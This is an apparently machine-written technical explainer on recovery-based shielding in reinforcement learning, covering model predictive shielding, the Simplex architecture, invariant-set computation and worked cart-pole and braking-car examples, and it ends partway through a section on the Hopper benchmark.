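# Recovery-based shielding in reinforcement learning: how it works, what it guarantees and what it costs

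## A learned policy with a trusted backup

Recovery-based shielding is a method for keeping a reinforcement learning system safe while it learns and after deployment. A learned policy controls the system as long as a second, trusted policy could still return it to states that engineers have verified as safe. If an action of the learned policy would make that return impossible, the trusted policy acts instead. The shield is the rule that selects between the two policies at every step.

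In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. At each time step the agent observes a state, such as the position and speed of a drone, and picks an action, such as a change of thrust. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and in current systems it is often a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones weigh less:

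J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The agent usually starts without knowing the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state. It therefore has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

### Why trial and error is dangerous

Exploration can lead an agent to take unsafe actions, but it isn't the only cause. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent that has stopped exploring and takes only its best-known actions may still choose an unsafe one. Designers can subtract reward for a collision, but the agent learns from that penalty only after it has collided.

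In a simulator, legged robots learn to walk over hundreds of thousands of episodes, and falls do no damage. On hardware, a fall can break the robot. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the number of falls before the robot learns a good policy as the real obstacle to training on hardware. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also cites slow interactions, costly resets and equipment wear, and concludes that large-scale random exploration in the physical world is generally impractical.

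One exception is the four-legged robot in *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), which learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of physical experience, with two quite different learning algorithms. The robot weighs 1.2 kilograms, has 3D-printed legs and costs about $2,200 in parts. It was designed to withstand the wear of exploration and to be easy to repair, and few machines that people want to control tolerate exploration as well.

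### One decision, step by step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses the cart-pole, a standard toy problem in which a cart runs along a track with a pole balanced on top. The only control is the cart's acceleration to the left or right. The learned policy's task is to move the cart to the right. The safety requirement is that the pole stay within 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) of vertical. The backup policy's only task is to steady the pole.

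The shield uses two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that the specification allows. For the cart-pole, this is every state with the pole inside the limit, however fast it is falling. The invariant set is a smaller region inside the safe set that the system never leaves while the backup policy acts. For the cart-pole, it consists of states in which the pole is nearly upright and nearly still.

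Suppose the learned policy proposes a hard acceleration to the right. The shield uses a model of the dynamics to compute the state this acceleration would produce, then simulates the backup policy from that state for up to N steps, where N is the recovery horizon. If the simulated pole returns to the invariant set without passing the limit, the cart carries out the proposed acceleration. Otherwise, the cart carries out the backup policy's action, which is called an override. The shield repeats this check at every time step.

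A state that passes the check is called recoverable, meaning that one learned action followed by the backup policy keeps the system in the safe set and brings it to the invariant set within N steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this definition. Bastani instead applies the term to the state that the learned action leads to, but the idea is the same.

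An override can be short, because the learned policy regains control as soon as its proposed actions pass the check again. In Bastani's example of a running robot, the backup policy slows the robot down but need not bring it to a stop.

### Why the proof can ignore the neural network

If the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly, safety follows by induction over time steps. Suppose the backup policy can bring the system safely back to the invariant set from its current state. If the learned action passes the check, the backup policy can also do this from the next state, because that is what the check tests. If the action fails, the backup policy acts instead and moves the system one step along a safe return path. In both cases the system can still return safely, so a run that begins in the invariant set never leaves the safe set.

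This argument holds however the learned policy picks its actions, even if the policy is untrained, half-trained or badly wrong. This matters in reinforcement learning because every training update changes the network, so a proof about the old network would no longer apply. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) states more generally that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes.

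The main controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g in May 2016. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers did not need to predict how an unconscious pilot would move the stick.

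Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the same division of labour with two sorting programs. One is fast, but nobody has managed to verify it. The other is slow but has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program, with a safeguard that stops it from altering the items themselves, and then does a quick check that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the items are always sorted correctly, whatever the fast program does.

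The safety proof now depends on the backup policy, the invariant set and the model of the dynamics rather than on the learned policy. The first two are often manageable. Goodall uses a linear backup controller, which corrects the system in proportion to its distance from a resting state, and workable methods exist for computing an invariant set for such controllers. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace an advance proof about the backup controller. The model is the weaker point. Könighofer and colleagues warn that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not protect the system from reaching that state.

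An experiment by Bastani shows the benefit of this separation. He trained a cart-pole policy on runs of 200 steps and then used it for runs of 1,000. Without a shield, the policy moved the cart well, but its measured probability of being in a safe state was essentially zero. With the shield, that probability was 100%. The unshielded policy had also been perfectly safe on 200-step runs, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the problem.

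### Three events called a violation

A count of "violations" means little until one knows which event the authors counted. The word can refer to any of these:

- **An unsafe proposal.** The learned policy proposes an action after which the backup policy could no longer guarantee a return. Nothing has happened to the machine yet, and the shield overrides the action.
- **An exit from the invariant set.** The system is outside the region that the backup policy can hold indefinitely, but still in the safe set. This is routine, since a cart that never left the invariant set would hardly move.
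- **A breach of the safe set.** The pole has passed its limit, or the robot is on the ground.

A system that leaves the invariant set can sometimes be recovered, but not always. Goodall plots two cart-pole trajectories that both start outside the invariant set but inside the safe set. The backup policy brings one of them back, while the other leaves the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but it will cover those two feet in about 14 milliseconds, and no brake can stop it in time.

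Interventions can far outnumber real failures. In simulations by Daneshmand and colleagues, a recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves an inner region around its upright posture. On a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7% of these interventions ended in a fall, or about one in eleven. On another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, the rate was more than forty times lower, or fewer than one in 450. Treating intervention counts as failure counts would therefore overstate failures on both robots, by very different factors.

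Terminology makes this worse, because different papers use "safe" for different regions. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) divided the states of a plant into operational, hazardous and mishap states, and later authors made similar divisions under other names.

| Source | Inner region | In between | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
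| Goodall | invariant set | rest of the safe set | outside the safe set |
| Hobbs and colleagues | safe set | rest of the constraint set | outside the constraint set |
| Könighofer and colleagues | safe states | dangerous states | unsafe states |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | safe region | outside the safe region, still upright | fall |
| Sha and colleagues | operational states | hazardous states | mishap states |

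The rows match only roughly. Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous if the environment can force a failure from it whatever the agent does, whereas many of the states in Goodall's middle region are recoverable.

Most guarantees specify what the shield does when the learned policy proposes an unsafe action or the system leaves the invariant set. Under those rules, the system never leaves the safe set, or does so with at most some small probability. The guarantees do not cover a system that has already left the safe set, so designers need a separate fallback for that case, such as braking or landing.

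### Limits on average cost

The best-known alternative is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for instance a cost of 1 for every collision. The task is to find a policy π that maximises the expected total reward J(π) while keeping the expected total cost of a run, C(π), at or below a threshold d that the designer chooses.

This limits the average cost across runs. If d = 1, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every run meets the limit, and so does a policy that incurs no cost in 99 runs and a cost of 100 in the hundredth. If the method also discounts costs, later failures count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of a collision at the start. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) consider the approach often inappropriate where safety is critical, and Bastani wrote that such methods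 typically do not guarantee safety.

A shield is meant to keep the system in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, whereas constrained learning limits the average cost. Unless ε is zero, the shield's bound also permits occasional failures. The two limits can coincide. If the cost is 1 for a run with any breach and 0 for a run without one, and nothing is discounted, then the expected cost is the probability of a breach. The approaches still differ in how they enforce the limit. Constrained learning adjusts the policy until its average cost meets the threshold, and policies from early in training may far exceed it. A shield checks every action before the system carries it out, so its protection can begin with the first training step if the model and the backup policy are already good enough.

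Daneshmand and colleagues note that cost limits suit tasks in which some failures are tolerable. A strict shield can be too restrictive for such tasks. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small decision problem whose best solution within the cost limit requires an action that a classic shield would block.

### From factory control to learned policies

Engineers were backing up complex controllers with simple ones before the approach was used in reinforcement learning. Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that factories and defence systems could replace control software while it was running. In a demonstration, they let audience members insert arbitrary bugs into a program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and reported that control could improve but not degrade. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its normal controller is new and complex, and should keep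 the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the long-proven control laws of the 747, can stabilise. In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller kept control permanently once it had taken over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to return control to a neural controller and retrain it in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019).

Shields came from hardware verification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small, automatically constructed component to a design too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic-light controller that may optimise traffic in any way, as long as the two roads never have green at once. The shield must correct every forbidden output and otherwise interfere as little as possible.

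In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at AAAI 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended the idea to learning agents. They compute the shield before training, from a formal specification and a coarse finite model of the environment, by solving a game in which the environment plays against the agent. The solution accounts for future steps because some dangers must be avoided before anything looks wrong, as when a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or correct the agent's chosen action.

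Computing safe actions for all states in advance is infeasible for many robots because the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Bastani's model predictive shielding avoids this by checking only the current state during operation and relying on a backup policy for safety. The method requires known, deterministic dynamics.

Shielding in the wider sense now covers all of these lines of work. Könighofer and colleagues describe it as a family of methods that compute shields from a specification and a model, with absolute or probabilistic guarantees. They count the Simplex-based designs among its extensions to continuous systems. Shields can already handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. One open problem they list is how to obtain a reliable model of the world. The two 2026 papers from Imperial College London address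 that problem. Goodall learns the dynamics from data and keeps a backup policy supplied by engineers, while Goodall and Belardinelli learn both the dynamics and the backup policy.

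## When the shield switches with known dynamics

Bastani's model predictive shielding requires known, deterministic dynamics. The next state is a fixed function of the current state and the action, x′ = f(x, u), so a program can simulate any plan before the machine carries it out. Bastani also assumes accurate perception, so the program has the true positions of all obstacles.

As in the cart-pole example, the program simulates one learned action, which leads to x′, and then the backup policy. The simulation stops at the first of three events:

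1. A simulated state, x′ included, lies outside the safe set. The check fails.
2. A simulated state lies in the invariant set. The check succeeds.
3. The backup policy has taken N actions without either result. The check fails.

The program repeats the check after every executed action, so most of the simulated recoveries are never carried out. In Bastani's pseudocode, the loop examines N states starting with x′, so the backup policy has only N − 1 actions.

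The computation per step grows in proportion to N. If the check doesn't finish in time, the program can treat it as failed and take the backup action, which is safe whether or not the check would have passed.

### Why a way back always remains

Let B be the set of states from which the backup policy, acting alone, keeps the system in the safe set and brings it to the invariant set within N actions. Every state in B is safe, so we only need to show by induction that the system never leaves B.

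The check admits only learned actions that lead to a state in B, so it remains to show that the backup policy also keeps the system in B. If the system is outside the invariant set, the backup policy takes one step along a safe path that reaches the invariant set in at most N actions. At most N − 1 actions then remain, so the new state is also in B. If the system is already inside the invariant set, the backup policy keeps it there, and the whole invariant set belongs to B. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later extension of the method, states this half of the proof by calling the backup policy "closed" under the set of recoverable states.

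The induction needs a starting point. Bastani assumes that every run begins in the invariant set, though any state in B would do.

Simulating N steps is enough to guarantee safety indefinitely, because the invariant set ensures it after step N. The theorem doesn't guarantee progress on the task, and would hold even for a shield that rejected every learned action. How much the learned policy may do depends on the size of B, which depends on N and the quality of the backup policy.

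### A car and a wall

For example, a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its program selects an action every 0.5 seconds, and its brakes slow it at 5 m/s². The safe set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. The invariant set contains the states in which the car is stopped before the wall and can stay there indefinitely by holding the brakes. The backup policy is full braking.

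The learned policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one time step. During that step the car would travel

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

and reach 21 m/s. To stop from that speed it needs another

21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 m.

The action therefore passes only if the wall is at least 54.35 m away. Braking at once takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. If the wall is at least 40 m but less than 54.35 m away, the shield must override the action, because the car can still stop in time now but could not after accelerating. Holding the speed at 20 m/s for one step and then braking takes 10 + 40 = 50 m, so with the wall 52 m away the car may hold its speed but not increase it.

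At less than 40 m, no action can prevent the crash. The induction proof shows that the car never gets that close if it starts the run with enough room to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use the same pattern to define a safe distance between two cars, in which the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes to a full stop. They also point out that a car boxed in by traffic has no action that guarantees it will not be hit. A wall is easier to handle than another driver because its future position is known.

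### When N is too short for a full stop

Braking from 21 m/s takes 4.2 seconds, or 8.4 time steps, so the backup policy needs nine actions. With N = 8, the simulation ends after four seconds of braking, while the car is still moving at 1 m/s, so the check fails no matter how far away the wall is.

Each braking action removes 2.5 m/s, so with a horizon of N actions, the shield rejects any action that would leave the car travelling faster than 2.5N m/s. This limits the car to 20 m/s with a horizon of eight actions and 10 m/s with a horizon of four. The car remains safe but drives more slowly than it needs to.

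The check keeps the car safe only because it requires the simulated car to reach the invariant set. Without that condition, an action would pass whenever all the simulated states were safe. With N = 6, the simulation covers three seconds of braking, in which the car travels 40.5 m and slows to 6 m/s. Adding the 10.25 m covered while accelerating gives 50.75 m, so the proposed action would pass with the wall 52 m away. But after accelerating, the car would have only 41.75 m left and would need 44.1 m to stop. It would hit the wall at almost 5 m/s under full braking.

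In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe the general effect of a longer backup horizon. With a horizon of zero, the set of states from which the backup policy can recover is just the invariant set, and a longer horizon enlarges it. The gain eventually stops, and for the car's proposal any horizon beyond nine actions gives the same answer as nine.

### Only one moment to switch

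Even with a long horizon, the shield can override the learned policy needlessly because it checks only one plan, in which the learned policy acts for one step and the backup policy then takes over. That plan is sometimes unsafe even though the learned policy could safely continue for several seconds before handing over.

Kim and colleagues compared model predictive shielding with gatekeeper, a method that simulates many switching times and keeps the latest one that works. Gatekeeper accepts every action that passes model predictive shielding's single check, because switching after one step is among the options it simulates. It also accepts some actions that fail that check.

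A simulation of a robot in a narrow hallway demonstrated the difference. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and the only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. The main controller heads for the goal, while the backup policy drives to the pocket and stays there. Under model predictive shielding, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket for the obstacle to pass once, then reached the goal. Averaged over five trials, the main controller was in control for 55.3% of steps with model predictive shielding and 87.5% with gatekeeper.

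Both methods gave the backup policy 12 seconds, so the horizon does not explain the gap. The original gatekeeper took 10.86 milliseconds per decision and the single check took 1.31, but simulating the candidate plans in parallel cut the gatekeeper's time to 1.30 milliseconds.

The main controller in these trials was a simple hand-designed one, so they did not test a drawback that gatekeeper has when the policy is still learning. Gatekeeper's plan may rely on several seconds of the main controller's behaviour, and a training update or a random exploratory action in that time can invalidate the plan. Bastani's check relies on the learned policy for only one action, which the program already knows.

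### Brakes weaker than the model's

Suppose that the road is wet and the car can really brake at only 4 m/s², while the shield still simulates 5 m/s². All the stopping distances change:

| Braking | Stop at once | Accelerate for 0.5 s, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (model) | 40 m | 54.35 m |
| 4 m/s² (real) | 50 m | 65.4 m |

The shield lets the car accelerate when the wall is 60 m away. The car is then 49.75 m from the wall but needs 55.1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6.6 m/s (24 km/h). If it had braked immediately, it would have stopped with 10 m to spare.

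Checking again at every step does not help, because when the shield orders full braking half a second later, full braking is no longer enough. The induction fails at the accepted action because the check placed x′ in B, although the real car could not recover from x′.

A designer can guard against this by simulating the weakest braking the car might have. If the shield assumes 4 m/s² and the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the car stays safe, but the shield rejects the proposal to accelerate at distances between 54.35 m and 65.4 m, an 11 m range in which accelerating would have been safe. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics.

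The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists the model as one of several assumptions behind such methods, along with an accurate estimate of the current state, a correct account of the uncertainty, and a feasible backup plan.

Bastani's theorem covers only the states at the moments of decision. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m between decisions, so a simulation could put it in front of a pedestrian at one step and past the pedestrian at the next without ever producing an unsafe state. Kim and colleagues restate the check in continuous time, requiring safety at every instant of the plan. A program that simulates in discrete steps needs small steps or an added safety margin to ensure safety between steps.

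### A backup for a pole that wants to fall

A stationary car stays where it is. A pole balanced exactly upright and motionless on a cart is also at rest, but the slightest disturbance makes it fall. A backup policy that only repeated the resting action would hold this unstable equilibrium only if there were no disturbances.

Bastani splits the backup policy into two controllers. A recovery policy brings the system from wherever the learned policy has taken it to the neighbourhood of an equilibrium. An equilibrium controller then keeps it there.

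Only the equilibrium controller needs a proof in advance. Bastani builds it by replacing the dynamics near the equilibrium with a linear approximation and computing a linear-quadratic regulator, the linear feedback rule that minimises a quadratic penalty on deviations and control effort. The computation also yields a function

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where x is the deviation from equilibrium and P is a matrix. V(x) is the total future penalty from x under the linear approximation, so in that approximation it falls as the controller brings the system to rest.

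The real system is not linear, and V may rise when the pole leans too far. Bastani therefore looks for a threshold ε such that every state x with V(x) ≤ ε is safe and one step of the controller from x does not increase V. The region V(x) ≤ ε is then an invariant set, so a system that starts inside it stays inside it under the controller.

To find ε, a solver has to prove that certain polynomials are never negative, which is intractable in general. Bastani instead requires each polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, a standard, stronger condition that guarantees it is never negative. Efficient solvers exist for this version. Any region they certify is invariant for the polynomial dynamics they are given, though a larger invariant region may exist. The cart-pole's real equations contain sines and cosines, so Bastani uses a degree-five polynomial approximation, and the certificate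 strictly applies only to that approximation.

The cart-pole has an equilibrium at every position along the track. In Bastani's final version, the controller steers towards the nearest one, which it chooses again at each step. In the printed proof, Bastani assumes that a state in the invariant set of some equilibrium is also in the invariant set of the nearest one. This may not be true, because V depends on position, speed and angle in combination. In an earlier draft, and in the robust version for random dynamics, the controller avoids this problem by storing the equilibrium it first chose and keeping to it.

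The recovery policy can be any controller, even a neural network, because the shield simulates what it would do before relying on it. With a poor recovery policy, more simulated recoveries fail and the shield overrides more often, but the proof still holds. For the cart-pole, Bastani trained the recovery policy by reinforcement learning, starting from safe states that the learned policy had visited.

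### What the cart-pole experiments measured

In Bastani's simulations, the cart had a target velocity of 0.1. The learned policy and the recovery policy were each a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units. Training runs started near upright and lasted 200 steps. The shield used N = 100.

Bastani compared three controllers over 100 random runs each: the learned policy alone, the full shield, and a shield without the recovery policy, which he describes as N = 0. The reward was the distance the cart travelled.

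On 200-step runs, all three were safe 100% of the time. The unshielded policy earned the most reward, the full shield earned less, and the shield without a recovery policy earned the least, because the cart could not leave the invariant set and so hardly moved. The comparison between the two shields is the clearest evidence that the recovery horizon helps, because the cart travelled farther when it could leave the invariant set with a tested way back.

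The full shield also earned less reward than the unshielded policy and prevented no measured failures. Its overrides may still have been necessary, because a pole that is still up at step 200 may already be impossible to save. On the 1,000-step runs, the same learned policy failed without a shield, while both shields remained at 100%.

Bastani reports a near-zero safety probability for that failure, which he defines as the chance that a randomly chosen state from a run is safe. Under that definition, the probability should be at least a fifth, because the first 200 steps of a long run should look like a short run, in which the policy never failed. The result makes more sense as the share of runs that stayed safe throughout. On either reading, the unshielded policy was unsafe on the longer task.

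The theorem predicts the shields' 100% when the shield's model matches the simulated system. This result shows that the implementation works, but the experiment did not test a wrong model or a physical cart.

### Proving the learned policy safe in advance

The main alternative is to verify the learned policy itself before deployment. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this by training a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A tree divides the state space into regions with a simple rule in each, so a solver can search all the starting states at once for one that leads to failure. If it finds none, the policy is safe for the period examined.

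The cart-pole proof covered every starting state within 0.05 of zero in position, speed, angle and angular speed. It used a linear approximation of the dynamics and established safety for the first ten time steps. When the proof failed for a toy version of the game Pong, the solver found a case in which the policy missed the ball, and making the paddle slightly longer solved the problem. On a real machine, the task can seldom be changed to suit the policy, and verification alone does not repair an unsafe policy.

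In *Safe Planning via Model Predictive Shielding*, the earlier draft of his paper, Bastani (2019) measured how the running time of this kind of verification grew between 10 and 20 steps. Extrapolating that growth to 200 steps gives more than 10³⁰ years. If the growth is exponential, this implies that every ten additional steps multiply the time by roughly a hundred. He also tried to verify the learned cart-pole policy using a linear approximation with a bound on its error, but the bound grew too fast to prove safety for even three steps.

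The estimate in years is poor evidence about verification in general. It was extrapolated from short horizons for one method, which was designed for decision trees, whereas the shielded policy was a neural network. The final version of the paper contains no timing comparison. It still makes sense that advance verification takes longer, because it has to cover every starting state and every path from it, while the shield simulates one path from one state, with at most 100 backup actions in Bastani's experiments. However, the shield repeats this simulation at every step of every run, and it still needs an advance proof for the small region around the equilibrium.

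The difference in computation between verification and shielding grows when a policy must work in new surroundings. To verify a policy for any arrangement of obstacles, engineers have to include the obstacles' positions in the state, and every added variable can multiply the computation required. The shield only has to simulate a return to safety among the obstacles actually present.

Testing safety instead of proving it is also hard to scale. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. They calculated that road tests would need to cover about 30 billion miles to show that a car meets this target, and would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

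## The backup controller and the states it can hold

Goodall's shield relies on a backup controller and an invariant set that engineers supply before training starts. These two inputs largely determine how much the shield restricts the learned policy.

### A linear rule for returning to rest

At an equilibrium, a fixed control u_eq keeps the system in a fixed state x_eq. Near that state, a smooth system behaves almost as if it were linear:

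x′ − x_eq ≈ A(x − x_eq) + B(u − u_eq)

The matrix A describes how a small deviation carries over to the next step, and B describes how a small change in the control affects the deviation at that step. Engineers obtain both by differentiating the equations of motion. If they have only a simulator, they can nudge each variable and measure the effect.

The linear-quadratic regulator, which Bastani also uses, minimises the sum over all future steps of

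(x − x_eq)ᵀQ(x − x_eq) + (u − u_eq)ᵀR(u − u_eq).

The designer picks the weight matrices Q and R. A large Q penalises deviations and gives a forceful controller, while a large R saves control effort. For a linear system without control limits, the best controller multiplies the deviation by one fixed matrix K:

u = u_eq − K(x − x_eq), with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

P is the matrix from Bastani's function V(x) = xᵀPx, and it solves the equation P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPBK. A computer solves this equation once in advance, and each backup action then takes one matrix multiplication. The control rule has a plus sign in the Technical University of Munich's manual for AROC, a toolbox for designing verified controllers. This only reverses the sign of K.

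For the cart-pole, all four entries of Goodall's K are negative, so the controller pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans. If the cart is too far to the right, the controller first pushes it farther right. This tips the pole to the left, and the cart can then follow the pole back.

### How recovery extends the usable region

A system with one state variable x shows how the sets relate. Its dynamics are x′ = 1.2x + u, so without control any deviation from 0 grows by 20% per step. The control u must lie between −1 and 1, and the specification allows x between −10 and 10. With Q = 0.56 and R = 1, the regulator's gain is K = 0.7. The rule u = −0.7x gives x′ = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step.

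This rule stays within the control limit only while x is within 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 of zero. That interval is invariant, because halving a deviation never takes the system out of it. Farther out, the backup policy can only apply full force. From x = 4, full force moves the system to 3.8, then 3.56, and into the invariant interval after seven steps. From x = 6, the system moves outward to 6.2 even at full force, and it leaves the safe set by the ninth step under any controller.

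| Set | Largest deviation from 0 |
|---|---|
| Invariant set of the linear rule | 1.43 |
| States from which the backup policy returns within 10 steps | 4.42 |
| Largest set that any controller can hold | 5 |
| Safe set | 10 |

Recovery roughly triples the usable range. With 20 steps the range reaches 4.91, close to the limit of 5, because full force is the best possible action here. A weaker backup policy would fall short of that limit however long the horizon.

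The larger region is invariant under the backup policy, as in the proof for Bastani's shield, but nobody has to compute it in advance. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a similar fact about predictive control, that the states from which a robust plan exists form an implicitly defined invariant set.

A smaller proven set would still reduce the recoverable range. If engineers could prove invariance only for deviations up to 0.01, the backup policy would need up to eight more steps to reach the set. With a horizon of 10 steps, the recoverable range would shrink from 4.42 to 2.85.

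Uncertainty makes a small invariant set even more restrictive. A shield that predicts with a learned model allows an action only if the whole range of likely outcomes fits inside the set. If the prediction is uncertain by 0.02 in either direction, that range is wider than an interval of ±0.01, so the shield overrides every action, even when the system is at rest.

### Proving that a set is invariant

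With several variables and unknown disturbances, a proof of invariance has to cover every path that could start in the set. Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, look for the largest set they can find that meets these conditions from every state in it, under every disturbance within known bounds:

- The system is in the set again at the next decision.
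- It satisfies the constraints at every moment until then.
- The controller stays within the limits of the motors or brakes.

The condition on the time between decisions closes a gap in Bastani's theorem for states inside the invariant set, but not for states the system passes through on its way back to the set.

For general nonlinear systems, no program can compute exactly which states are reachable. Schäfer and colleagues therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain all the reachable states, by replacing the dynamics with a linear approximation and adding a bound on its error. If this larger set fits inside the candidate set, the true reachable set does too, so the candidate is invariant. Otherwise, the method rejects the candidate, even though it may be invariant.

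They represent the sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m, called generators, and contains every point

c + λ₁g₁ + … + λ_m g_m, with each λ between −1 and 1.

A zonotope in the plane is a parallelogram if it has two generators and a hexagon if it has three. A box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners, but Schäfer and colleagues need only 100 generators for a zonotope of that dimension. A program applies a linear map to a zonotope by multiplying the centre and each generator by a matrix. It adds the effect of a disturbance by appending more generators.

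The search begins with a set computed for the linearised system. In each round, the algorithm solves one convex optimisation problem to change the lengths of the generators while keeping their directions fixed. The set's volume never falls between rounds, and the search stops when the volume hardly grows. Because these rounds use quick approximations of the reachable set, the algorithm checks the final set rigorously. If that check fails, it enlarges its approximations and tries again, but success is not guaranteed. For the pendubot, an underactuated arm with four state variables, the algorithm converged on a set that it could not verify.

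On a laptop, the algorithm took 8 seconds for one mass on a spring, which has two state variables, and 124 seconds for a chain of ten masses, which has twenty. It took about a minute for a cart-pole.

### An invariant set belongs to one controller

Schäfer and colleagues optimise the controller and the set together, and their controller is not a linear-quadratic regulator. Goodall fixes the regulator first, then uses AROC to compute a set for it. The order matters because one controller may be able to keep the system inside a set that is too large for another.

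One of Goodall's simpler tasks shows the difference between states that some control can keep safe and states that the backup policy can keep safe. A point travels along a road and must keep its speed at or below 0.01. Goodall treats the whole safe set as invariant, on the grounds that some control can always slow the point down. Full braking does lower the speed by 0.002 per step, twice the largest disturbance. But the backup policy is u = −14.04v, where v is the speed, and at the speed limit it lowers the speed by only 0.00014 per step. With the constants printed in the paper, the largest disturbance could raise the speed from the limit to almost 0.011 in one step while the backup policy is in control.

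The safe set here is control invariant, meaning that some controller can keep the system inside it. But Goodall's theorem requires that the backup policy itself can do so. The theorem therefore does not explain the 100% safety measured on this task at the end of training.

### The largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids the dependence on a particular backup policy. For every state x it computes

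V(x) = the largest safety margin that any controller could maintain for all time, against the worst disturbances.

The margin is the distance to the edge of the safe set, and it is negative outside that set. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set in which some controller can keep the system safe. In the one-variable example, this is the interval from −5 to 5. The computation also yields a controller that keeps the system in this set, so a shield can override the learned policy with it when the system is about to leave.

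V is the solution of a partial differential equation, which is usually solved on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a cart-pole with four variables needs 100 million points, and a robot with 11 variables needs 10²². Even a very coarse grid of ten points per variable would have 100 billion points for the robot. Goodall rejects the method for larger systems because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Schäfer and colleagues reject it for the same reason.

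AROC also includes a method that lies between a grid and a single zonotope. It starts from a small region around the equilibrium and divides the surroundings into boxes. If the reachable set from a box returns to the starting region without breaking a constraint, the algorithm adds the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries the parts, up to a fixed number of times. In effect, the method checks recovery in advance for whole boxes of states. The number of boxes can also grow quickly with the dimension.

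Zonotope methods handle more variables but can miss much of the largest set. *Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis* (Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) replaced the linear approximation of the dynamics with a polynomial one and also let the centre of the set move. The new set had 7.3 times the volume of the old one for a cart-pole, and 1,009 times for a chain of five masses with ten variables. The second increase is roughly equivalent to doubling the set's width in each of ten directions, which multiplies its volume by 1,024. Doubling the width still gives the learned policy much more room.

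Computing the larger sets took longer. For the chain of five masses, each optimisation round took 128.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 seconds for the linear method. The comparison does not measure how much of the largest possible set either method found.

### A robot that only stood still

Goodall's largest test used Hopper-v5, a standard benchmark in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward without falling. The controller receives 11 observations of the robot's posture and velocities and sets 3 joint torques. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus a bonus for forward speed, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The safe set contains the states in which the torso is at least 0.7 above the ground and within 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) of vertical.

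Goodall linearised the simulator's dynamics around a standing posture, computed a linear-quadratic regulator and adjusted u_eq so that the robot would hold that posture. The candidate for the invariant set was an ellipsoid,

(x − x_eq)ᵀP(x − x_eq) ≤ c.

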